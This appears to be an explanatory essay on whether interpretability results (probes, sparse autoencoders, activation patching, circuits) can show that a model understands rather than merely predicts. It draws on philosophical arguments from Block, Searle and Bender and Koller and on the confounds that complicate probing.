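# Can interpretability results show that a model understands rather than merely predicts?

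## How a predictive model works and how researchers look inside it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what a trained neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. Researchers in the field have long asked whether a network that predicts well has also learned the structure behind its data, and whether evidence from inside the network can settle the question. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated solar systems until it could predict a planet's next position almost perfectly, and then asked whether it had learned Newton's mechanics.

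A model's accuracy alone cannot show whether it understands what it predicts. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus and could forecast positions precisely, but he had no explanation of why planets move that way. Isaac Newton's laws later supplied one, and they also covered problems unrelated to orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) makes the same distinction between predicting what happens next and capturing why it happens. A network with excellent forecasts may or may not have captured why, so researchers examine the numbers it computes on the way to its answer.

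### Prediction, layers and activations

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the outputs do too. In each step of training by prediction, the network receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next item. The training program then shifts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the item that actually came next. It repeats this step an enormous number of times, each time on another piece of data.

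In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Tokens can also stand for other things, such as coordinates in the planetary network.

The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is usually

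$$L = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11, and a token predicted with certainty adds nothing. Only the probabilities of the correct tokens enter the formula.

Most current language models, and the planetary network as well, are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. The update has two parts: attention brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the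 Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a running sum. Slightly simplified, the list after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell,$$

so every list equals the starting list plus whatever the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. To write a whole sentence, the model appends the token it has produced to the input and runs again.

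The numbers in these lists are the activations, the values that a network computes internally for a given input. They change with every sentence, picture or orbit, while the weights stay fixed after training. Nobody assigned the activations a meaning, but researchers can read each one exactly and overwrite any of them during a run, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a living brain.

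Some numbers in the list each have a meaning of their own. Number 212, for example, might rise whenever the text mentions something blue. Many others respond to several things that seem unrelated, so researchers have turned to directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the list. Each number is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added. With the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the list (5, 10, 2) gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 + 0 × 2 = 11. If the total is high when "bank" means a financial institution and near zero when it means the side of a river, the direction responds to that property of the input. A feature is any direction or single unit that responds to some property in this way.

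### Tools that read activations

A linear probe is a small model that researchers train to read one property off a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion. A researcher runs many photographs through an image network, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each set "lion" or "no lion". The probe then learns weights $W$ and an offset $b$ such that $g(Wh+b)$ gives the right label for activations $h$, where $g$ turns the raw result into probabilities. This produces a direction and an accuracy score on photographs held out of the probe's training. A high score means that the property is decodable, which means that a probe can read it whether or not the network itself uses it.

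Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, because probes measure the network without changing it. They attached probes at different depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and tried to read the category at each point. The probes' error fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last.

A probe can only test for a property that someone has already thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder doesn't need properties chosen in advance. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few features, drawn from a large set it has learned. Researchers train it on a large collection of unlabeled activations, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), without changing the original model.

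In more detail, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which nearly all entries are zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from it as $\hat h$. Training lowers

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises a large total of feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero; $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A list of 4,096 activations with an eightfold expansion would give 32,768 possible features. Some versions keep only the $k$ strongest, and Barez and colleagues report that $k$ is commonly between 32 and 150. For each list of activations, the autoencoder returns a short list of active features and their strengths. The features have no names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes down what they seem to have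 in common.

### Tools that change activations

In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes a model's activations to see the effect on the output. The three common kinds differ in what the researcher does to the activations.

In an ablation, a researcher picks an input, removes the contribution of one part of the network, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. Later layers still need numbers to work with, so the researcher must replace the missing values. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, mentions replacing them with zeros, averages, random values or values from another input. The effect of the ablation is the difference between the outputs with and without it. For example, if the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the effect is 0.7.

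*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines patching as overwriting activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two landmarks. A language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activation at one layer and one position, then runs the second prompt to confirm the normal answer, and finally runs the second prompt again with the saved activation in place of its own. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation carried enough of the difference between the two landmarks to change the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. In a real experiment, researchers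 repeat the swap over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts to map where it changes the answer.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output, leaving the weights unchanged. For example, to make a chatbot more likely to refuse requests, a researcher collects prompts that it refuses and comparable prompts that it answers, averages the activations over each group, and subtracts the average for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones. The difference is a direction $v$. While the chatbot works on a new prompt, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the chatbot may refuse even a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe.

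A circuit is a piece of the network's wiring diagram that describes how several parts work together. The nodes are components or features, and the connections show how information flows between them. Researchers start with a behaviour, usually specified by a set of prompts that bring it out, and look for the part of the diagram responsible for it. Barez and colleagues describe an automated method that works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting it if the result changes by less than a chosen threshold.

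In the best-known example, two attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) can together predict the rest of a repeated phrase. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace", and "Ada" appears again some paragraphs later. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "Lovelace" holds a record of "Ada". A head in a later layer matches that record to the current token, "Ada", and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. Researchers call this later head an induction head.

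### Why the training objective leaves the mechanism open

The loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns to the correct tokens. Two networks that assign the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if their internal computations are very different.

Two programs could both give the correct weekday for any date in 2025 but work differently. One stores 365 answers, while the other counts the days from 1 January, which was a Wednesday, and takes the remainder after division by seven. Because they agree on every date in 2025, their accuracy over that year cannot distinguish them. For 1 January 2026, the counting program correctly gives Thursday. The stored list has no entry for that date, and if it uses the answer for the same date a year earlier, it wrongly gives Wednesday. The stored list is a simple case of surface prediction, in which correct outputs come from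 regularities in the data, without the structure that generates those regularities.

Trained networks can also reach the right answer by different mechanisms. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never know the mechanisms it produces. For example, some image recognition models identify elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the animal's shape, and some identify fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding up his catch. The fingers are a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer and that the model relies on. The shortcut works in photographs that anglers take of their catch, so training to reduce the loss on such photographs does little to remove it.

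Alain and Bengio observe that the loss puts direct pressure only on a network's last layer, which has to present the answer in a form that the final step can use. This leaves the middle layers especially free in how they represent information. When earlier layers are also well organised, that is a by-product of the pressure on the last layer.

When several functions fit the data, a learner tends to arrive at some kinds rather than others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Barez and colleagues report, for example, that networks trained in the usual way learn simple statistics, such as how often single tokens occur, before more complicated ones. There is also a reasonable argument that enough varied data should favour real structure. A stored calendar for ten thousand years needs over 3.6 million entries, while the counting rule, once it allows for leap years, stays about as short as before.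 Vafa and colleagues describe the expectation that sequence prediction will uncover deeper truths as a central presumption behind today's large general-purpose models. This expectation may well hold in some cases, but the calendar example covers only an exact rule and a complete list. A network can also combine many partial rules, each good enough for some of the data, and the training objective does not rule this out.

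More testing often helps to tell the two mechanisms apart, and a test on dates in 2026 would have exposed the stored calendar at once. But any test covers finitely many inputs, and somebody has to guess in advance which inputs will make the two mechanisms give different answers. With models trained on much of the web, it is also hard to be sure that the test questions were not in the training data.

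### New cases and new science

If a model will only receive inputs like those in its tests, its test score is a fair guide to how it will perform, and the mechanism hardly matters. For new kinds of input, the score is a poor guide unless one knows what produced it. The fish classifier that relies on fingers will probably fail on a photograph from an aquarium, and a researcher who has found the shortcut can predict this. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it.

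The stakes are different in science, where a model may have captured something its users have not discovered. Networks predict the shape of a protein from its sequence, which people cannot do unaided. Sharkey and colleagues argue that when a system outperforms the tools people have designed for a scientific field, it is representing something about the world that people do not yet know. Barez and colleagues similarly suggest that chess and Go models may have found solutions their developers did not anticipate. Whether there is anything new to learn from a model depends on how it makes its predictions. A biologist can use accurate protein shapes however the network produces them, but she can learn about folding from the network only if it has captured more than regularities in the proteins it was trained on.

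## What it would mean for a model to understand

The argument from internal evidence to understanding has five premises:

1. Understanding a domain consists at least partly in holding its structure internally and using it.
2. The structure is in the model, and not only in the measuring tool or in a mere correlate.
3. The model uses the structure to produce its outputs.
4. No rival account fits the evidence equally well.
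5. The structure carries over to new problems.

If all five premises hold, the model has at least the part of understanding that premise 1 describes, so it does not merely predict. Premises 2 to 5 are claims about a particular model, which experiments can support or refute, but premise 1 is a claim about what understanding is, and no experiment on a network can establish it. The words "at least partly" in premise 1 leave room for understanding to involve something more, such as consciousness.

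### A machine that looks up every reply

A behaviourist would reject premise 1 because they think understanding depends only on what a system does, not on what goes on inside it. Alan Turing's test fits this view. A judge converses by teletype with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block first revised the test so that the result doesn't depend on how gullible the judge is. His version defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

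A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers searches them all and keeps those that read as conversations in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

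Block describes a machine that can reply sensibly in any possible hour-long conversation, but its programmers thought of every reply, including any clever puns. He concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". No test of its replies within the hour can reveal this, so whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on the process that produces it.

Block's argument allows for intelligent systems that work differently from a human brain. He imagines Martians whose psychology differs from ours in many engineering details, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence. He claims only that some processes, such as searching an enormous list, are not intelligent whatever they produce. He admits he cannot say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. The example is therefore a good reason to look inside a model but offers little guidance on what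 to look for.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. That gives $10^{1500}$ conversations of a hundred sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the behaviourist is making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

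In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) accepts Block's logic but uses the size of the table to work out what a real test can rule out. The storage a table needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold about $10^{120}$ bits and generously rounds this up to $10^{200}$. The base-2 logarithm of $10^{200}$ is a little under 670, and English carries about one bit per character, so a table as large as the universe would cover conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words. People speak that many words in less than a minute. A system that reliably passes longer tests, chosen at random, is not looking up its replies.

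The same calculation gives a much lower limit for an actual language model. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each stores about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is 40, which corresponds to 40 characters or eight words, so the model cannot contain a complete table of conversations of any useful length.

A model can still have memorised a great deal. Shieber's calculation assumes that the testers draw on the whole range of possible conversations, but many real test questions resemble text from the training data. The calculation also rules out only a complete table. Block suggested a hybrid machine that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and answering with a stock question. A network full of partial rules is a much more realistic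 alternative to understanding than the table, and it doesn't need an impossible amount of storage.

### Grasping connections and handling new cases

Many philosophers hold that understanding takes more than having true beliefs. In *The Value of Understanding* (2011), Grimm describes it roughly as the ability to grasp or see how the parts of the world are systematically related. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014), he adds that we primarily grasp the causal relationships themselves, or more broadly how things could and could not be, rather than a set of propositions. Jonathan Kvanvig similarly speaks of grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between items of information, as Beckmann and Queloz report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A student could memorise every sentence of a chapter on tides and still not understand tides,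 because she hasn't grasped how the facts are connected.

Suppose that a network predicts the pressure of a gas in a sealed container. For an ideal gas the pressure is

$$p = \frac{nRT}{V},$$

where $n$ is the amount of gas, $T$ its temperature above absolute zero, $V$ the volume and $R$ a constant. On the view of Grimm and Kvanvig, it would not be enough to decode temperature, volume and amount from the activations, since these could be like the student's memorised sentences. The relevant evidence is about how they are connected. If a researcher doubles the network's internal value for the temperature, the predicted pressure should double, and if she doubles the internal volume, it should halve.

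Alison Hills and Henk de Regt put more weight on what understanding enables a person to do. Beckmann and Queloz cite both for the idea that someone who understands can handle new circumstances and counterfactual questions. In Hills's account, a person who understands why something is true can also draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ. De Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its typical consequences without an exact calculation. A person who understands gases can tell at once that the pressure would have been lower in a larger container, even if nobody has built one.

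Success on new cases is much weaker evidence of an ability if the system might already have stored the answers, as Block's machine does for every conversation that fits into an hour. Internal evidence helps here. Researchers can check whether the same circuit handles familiar containers and a container half the size of the smallest in the training data. They can also change the network's internal value for temperature so that it contradicts the input, a situation for which the network is unlikely to have a stored answer, and check whether it predicts the pressure that the new temperature would produce.

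The two accounts give different results for a network that contains the gas law but usually relies on cruder rules, because the network has the right connections but its ability is unreliable.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections, and sort evidence from inside language models by the kind of connection it reveals.

Beckmann and Queloz say a network has conceptual understanding when a single feature represents many different appearances of one thing. For example, one feature in a language model responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)" and to code that draws eyes, though these inputs have almost nothing in common on the surface. Beckmann and Queloz concede that this alone doesn't establish a concept, since any efficient predictor will develop internal variables that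 correlate with whatever lies behind its data. They therefore also require the feature to help cause the model's successful behaviour, so even the lowest tier of understanding depends on premise 3.

State-of-the-world understanding connects features to form facts. A model has it when "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" expresses an internal link between Jordan and basketball, not just a likely string of words. This tier also includes facts that change while the model runs, such as the position on an Othello board. The Jordan example seems to merit the word "understanding" less than the others do, because a single link between a man and a sport is hard to distinguish from a remembered fact, and Beckmann and Queloz contrast understanding with the accumulation of facts. A whole board is a better case because every move changes how the pieces relate to one another.

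Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with one rule that generates them. For example, a small network learned addition on a clock face with 113 hours. It first memorised the sums it had seen, and later learned a general method that also worked for sums it had not seen.

Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding, because training fixes such a rule permanently. Fluid understanding would be the ability to discover a new rule on the spot, as in the ARC-AGI puzzles, where a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer how the first grid in each pair turns into the second. They say that this is typically harder for language models than for people. Scores have risen steeply, however, and the ARC Prize Foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the test. The score again measures only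 behaviour, so it doesn't show how the model found the rules.

All three tiers can exist in one model alongside memorised text and crude heuristics, and several mechanisms often work on the same question at once. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". In studies of syllogisms they describe, researchers found a circuit that correctly processes logical form, but mechanisms that respond to content sometimes override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruits. In another study they discuss, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model that matter only for particular inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer questions from memory, but largely kept its logical reasoning.

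People use heuristics too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that we, unlike models, can override them and look for fewer, more general principles. That may not always be true of people. Because models mix heuristics with more principled mechanisms, a discovered circuit can show that a model is able to work out an answer in a principled way, but a cruder mechanism may still have produced the output on any given question.

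### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that the world models researchers usually look for inside AI models fall short of human understanding. They use "world model" to mean internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Their three cases support the claim that having a world model is not the same as understanding, but they do not claim that AI models cannot understand.

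In a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, spring-loaded dominoes form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first. A signal runs down one row of dominoes if the computer finds a divisor, and down another if it finds none. Someone then asks why a certain domino in the divisor row never fell. A model that tracks every domino supports the answer that its neighbour never fell, and neither did the neighbour's neighbour, but the illuminating answer is that 641 is prime, so the computer found no divisor.

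This is a good objection to tracking states at the wrong level, but it is less convincing against internal structure in general, because a network could also represent divisibility and primality. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and answer that if researchers may add whatever abstract states they like, no failure could count against the claim that a model has a world model. That would be true if researchers added the states afterwards, but they can specify them in advance. For example, they might predict that a network has a feature for "divisible by 3", and that switching it on for 641 will make the network forecast a signal in the divisor row. If the forecast doesn't change, the prediction was wrong. Gupta and Pruthi are right, though, that saying a network has a world model means little until someone specifies the states.

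For mathematics they turn to Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want more from a proof than the assurance that every step is correct. They also want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi's most striking example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4 is the sum of two squares. For such a prime $p$, the proof considers all triples of positive whole numbers with

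$$x^2 + 4yz = p.$$

For $p = 13$, three triples of positive integers $(x, y, z)$ satisfy $x^2 + 4yz = p$: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A rather strange rule pairs off the triples and always leaves exactly one without a partner, in this case (1, 1, 3), so their number is odd. Swapping $y$ and $z$ also pairs off triples, and since their number is odd, it must leave at least one without a partner. In that triple $y = z$, so $p = x^2 + (2y)^2$. For 13 the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives $13 = 3^2 + 2^2$. Many mathematicians can easily check this proof and still struggle to see why anyone would have thought of it.

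A list of valid steps is clearly not enough for understanding. Gupta and Pruthi extend this point to world models by treating the lines of the proof as the states, but a network that tracks those lines has a model of a text, while the proof's domain is numbers. A model of numbers could include the triples, the two pairings and the reason the count must be odd. Gupta and Pruthi also cite Jeremy Avigad's list of abilities that show understanding of a proof, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a step is natural and outlining the proof. At least some of these abilities might have internal counterparts, such as a representation of the goal before the model reaches it. Beckmann and Queloz mention that researchers at Anthropic have identified circuits in a language model that plan the structure of a poem. A poem is not a proof, but the finding suggests that researchers can look for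 a goal inside a network.

The last case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. In 1913 Bohr proposed that electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and emit light when they jump to a lower one. The frequency $\nu$ of the light follows from the difference in energy,

$$h\nu = E_{\text{outer}} - E_{\text{inner}},$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant. He made this strange assumption because atoms emit light at sharply separated frequencies, which classical physics could not explain. Karl Popper held that someone who learns the theory without learning about this problem does not understand it as a solution to the problem. Gupta and Pruthi infer that a model which simulates electrons on their orbits may still not understand the theory.

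The case seems to conflate understanding the atom with understanding the history of physics. The link between the orbits and the spectral lines is part of understanding the atom. A network that represents the energy levels but cannot derive the lines lacks an important connection, and researchers can test for that. But a student may calculate the spectrum of hydrogen correctly, and work out how it would change if the levels were closer together, without knowing what puzzled physicists in 1913. It would be odd to deny that she understands the atom, although she may not understand why Bohr proposed the theory. Anyone who claims that a model understands therefore has to specify the domain.

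### Consciousness and contact with the world

John Searle would not be satisfied even if a network passed all these tests. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes. The people outside take his answers for a Chinese speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing more than he has in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. In later work he tied meaning to consciousness. For Searle, features and circuits would be more rules in the rulebook, and no interpretability result could show that a model understands.

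The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word. Block, who has a similar example of a tiny man operating a robot, draws a more limited conclusion. He thinks some systems of this kind are intelligent and others are not, and that it matters whether the causal relations among their internal states mirror those among ours. He also repeats William Lycan's warning about trusting such intuitions. A person shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's brain would see molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that this could be anyone's experience.

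Interpretability is unlikely to settle this dispute, because researchers don't agree on what internal sign of consciousness to look for. But the stored calendar and the counting program still differ, whichever side is right. Searle could accept that a network has learned to count days, and will therefore be right about 2026, and still refuse to call this understanding. Readers who agree with him can read the conclusion of the five-premise argument as a claim about structure alone.

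Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a different objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that meaning is a relation between the forms of language and something outside language, so a system trained only on the forms cannot learn that relation. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns the patterns of their messages. It can impersonate one of them in small talk, but when the other asks how to fend off a bear with sticks, it has no useful advice because it has never encountered sticks or bears.

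Bender and Koller limit the objection to models trained on form alone. Many current models also train on images, and Beckmann and Queloz note that one model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to both pictures and descriptions of it. The objection hardly applies to a network trained on planetary coordinates or protein sequences, because those data describe the domain directly and there is no speaker whose meaning the network could miss.

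The objection that a model's internal states aren't tied to the world has more force for models trained only on text. What people write about cities depends partly on where the cities are, so a network might learn from text which city lies north of which. It could still lack anything that ties this pattern to the real cities. Beckmann and Queloz cite a proposal by Mollo and Millière for what the tie might be. On this proposal, training keeps the internal states that help the model succeed, and this history gives them the function of representing something, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. A state can then represent something wrongly, just as a heart can fail to pump. Critics could still ask whether predicting text selects for states that track cities or only for states that track what people write about them.

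### When prediction requires the structure

Training rewards only prediction, but if premise 1 is correct, a network can predict by understanding, and in some domains it can hardly predict any other way. A model may therefore do both, although people often assume that it either understands or merely predicts.

Suppose that after a history $h$ the next item is $x$ with the true probability $q(x \mid h)$, and the network assigns it $p(x \mid h)$. The expected loss on that item is

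$$-\sum_x q(x \mid h)\log p(x \mid h) = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p).$$

$H(q)$ measures how inherently unpredictable the item is, and no network can reduce it. $D(q \,\|\, p)$ is the penalty for wrong probabilities, which is zero only if $p = q$. To reach the lowest possible loss, a network must therefore respond differently to two histories whenever they make different continuations likely, but it need not distinguish between histories otherwise.

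A text might describe a box that starts with 30 coins. In each of 30 steps, someone adds a coin or takes one out, and the last word gives the number left. There are $2^{30}$ (over a billion) possible histories but only 31 possible totals. A network that gets the last word right every time has to distinguish those totals, and keeping count is by far the most efficient way to do that. In this text, predicting the last word and keeping track of the coins are the same task.

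Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that a network learns to distinguish between inputs only when the distinction improves its predictions. This explains why a very good predictor may lack structure that a scientist cares about. For example, Kepler's ellipses already give precise forecasts, so a network trained only on orbits may gain nothing from learning Newton's law of force.

Real networks also don't reach the lowest possible loss. If a crude rule is right 99 times out of 100, training puts little pressure on the network to find the exact one. Even a network that tracks an Othello board seems to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough. A low loss is evidence of structure only if no simpler rule would have done nearly as well, and in most domains nobody knows in advance whether such a rule exists.

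## Finding information inside a model, and the confounders that imitate it

Premise 2 requires the structure to be in the model, not only in the measuring tool or a correlate. A high probe score doesn't establish this, because researchers can get a high score, or a feature with an apparently obvious meaning, from a network that lacks the property they have in mind. The usual reason is a confounder, a third factor that produces the evidence for a claim even though the claim is false.

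### Shortcuts and confounded claims

Suppose a network learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at two hospitals. One hospital treats far more pneumonia patients, and its technicians place a metal marker in the corner of every image. The network may rely on the marker instead of the lungs. The marker is then a shortcut, like the fingers in the photographs of fish, and the network will probably fail at a third hospital that uses no markers.

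Now suppose another network does rely on the lungs rather than a shortcut, and a researcher trains a probe to read from its activations whether the patient is over 65. The older patients in her data have pneumonia more often, so the probe scores well just by picking up the network's signs of pneumonia. If she concludes that the network represents age, she has mistaken a correlate of age for age itself.

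People often call both shortcuts and confounders spurious correlations, but they need different remedies. A developer removes a shortcut by changing the training data or the network, while a researcher corrects a confounded claim by changing her experiment. Her claim can be correct even if the network relies on a shortcut, for example if she claims that it has a feature for the metal marker. Confounded claims threaten premise 2. Shortcuts matter more for premise 5, because they tend to fail on new cases.

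### Probes that learn the task themselves

The pixels of a photograph already contain the information that it shows a lion, and a large enough probe could learn to find lions from the pixels alone. We would learn nothing about an image network from that probe's success. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, likewise, if a model's activations preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

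Their remedy is a control task, which measures how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a tag at random and kept it fixed. If "river" happened to draw the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. No language model could have learned such tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

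$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang obtained these results, in per cent, for activations from ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

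The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the largest one also gets nearly 93 per cent of the arbitrary tags right, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

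Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to each word's identity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are trivial because they always give a word the same tag, whereas in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is therefore a list of words and their tags, with the most frequent tag used for any word not on the list. The experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raise a further doubt. A probe that worked by prompting the language model reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80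 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other experiments suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word, so activations that make the word easy to read also make the tags easy to learn. A selectivity figure therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and no fixed threshold separates good probes from bad ones.

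Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, counting the probe's complexity as part of the description. They report that this avoids the search for a suitable probe size. Control tasks remain a standard baseline, however, and Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property. That inference is too strong, because a probe that reads a correlate of the property can also be highly selective.

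### Correlated properties

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents which words are medical terms. She trains a linear probe and tests it on 500 medical terms and 500 everyday words that were not in its training data. It classifies 90 per cent of them correctly. But 450 of the medical terms are rare and 450 of the everyday words are common, so a rule that labels rare words as medical and common words as everyday would also get 90 per cent right.

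She checks the errors and finds that the probe correctly classifies 895 of the 900 words that fit the rule, but only 5 of the 100 that break it, such as the common medical term "fever" and the rare everyday word "gazebo". She then builds a balanced test with 250 words of each kind: rare medical terms, common medical terms, rare everyday words and common everyday words. Half of these words fit the rule and half break it. At the same rates as before, the probe gets about 497 of the first 500 right and 25 of the second. Its total is 522 out of 1,000, or about 52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

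A control task would not have helped her detect the frequency confound. Random labels are unrelated to frequency, so a probe that reads only frequency would score about 50 per cent on them, giving it a respectable selectivity of 40 points.

The fall to 52 per cent refutes her claim about this probe, but the model may still represent medical terms. Frequency alone was nearly enough to classify the unbalanced words, so the probe could do well in training without using much else. A second probe trained on balanced words would test this. If it gets 85 per cent of new balanced words right, the activations distinguish medical terms by something other than frequency. If it also stays near 50 per cent, she has no evidence that they do, though they might do so in a form that a linear probe can't read.

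*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) contains an example of this problem. The researchers took activations from different points in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, and trained probes to predict which activations would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on them. These probes could still learn that early positions do better, but nothing more specific. The real probes beat them in all 50 comparisons at the main layers, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position alone cannot explain this difference,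 but another correlate that the researchers did not think to control for might.

### Narrow datasets

If a dataset contains only one kind of text, it may be impossible to tell a property from its correlate. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) picked single units in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model, and read the sentences that activated each one most strongly. Unit 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from the website Quora. It responded most to descriptions of historical events that began with a date when they came from Wikipedia, and to characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets when they came from novels.

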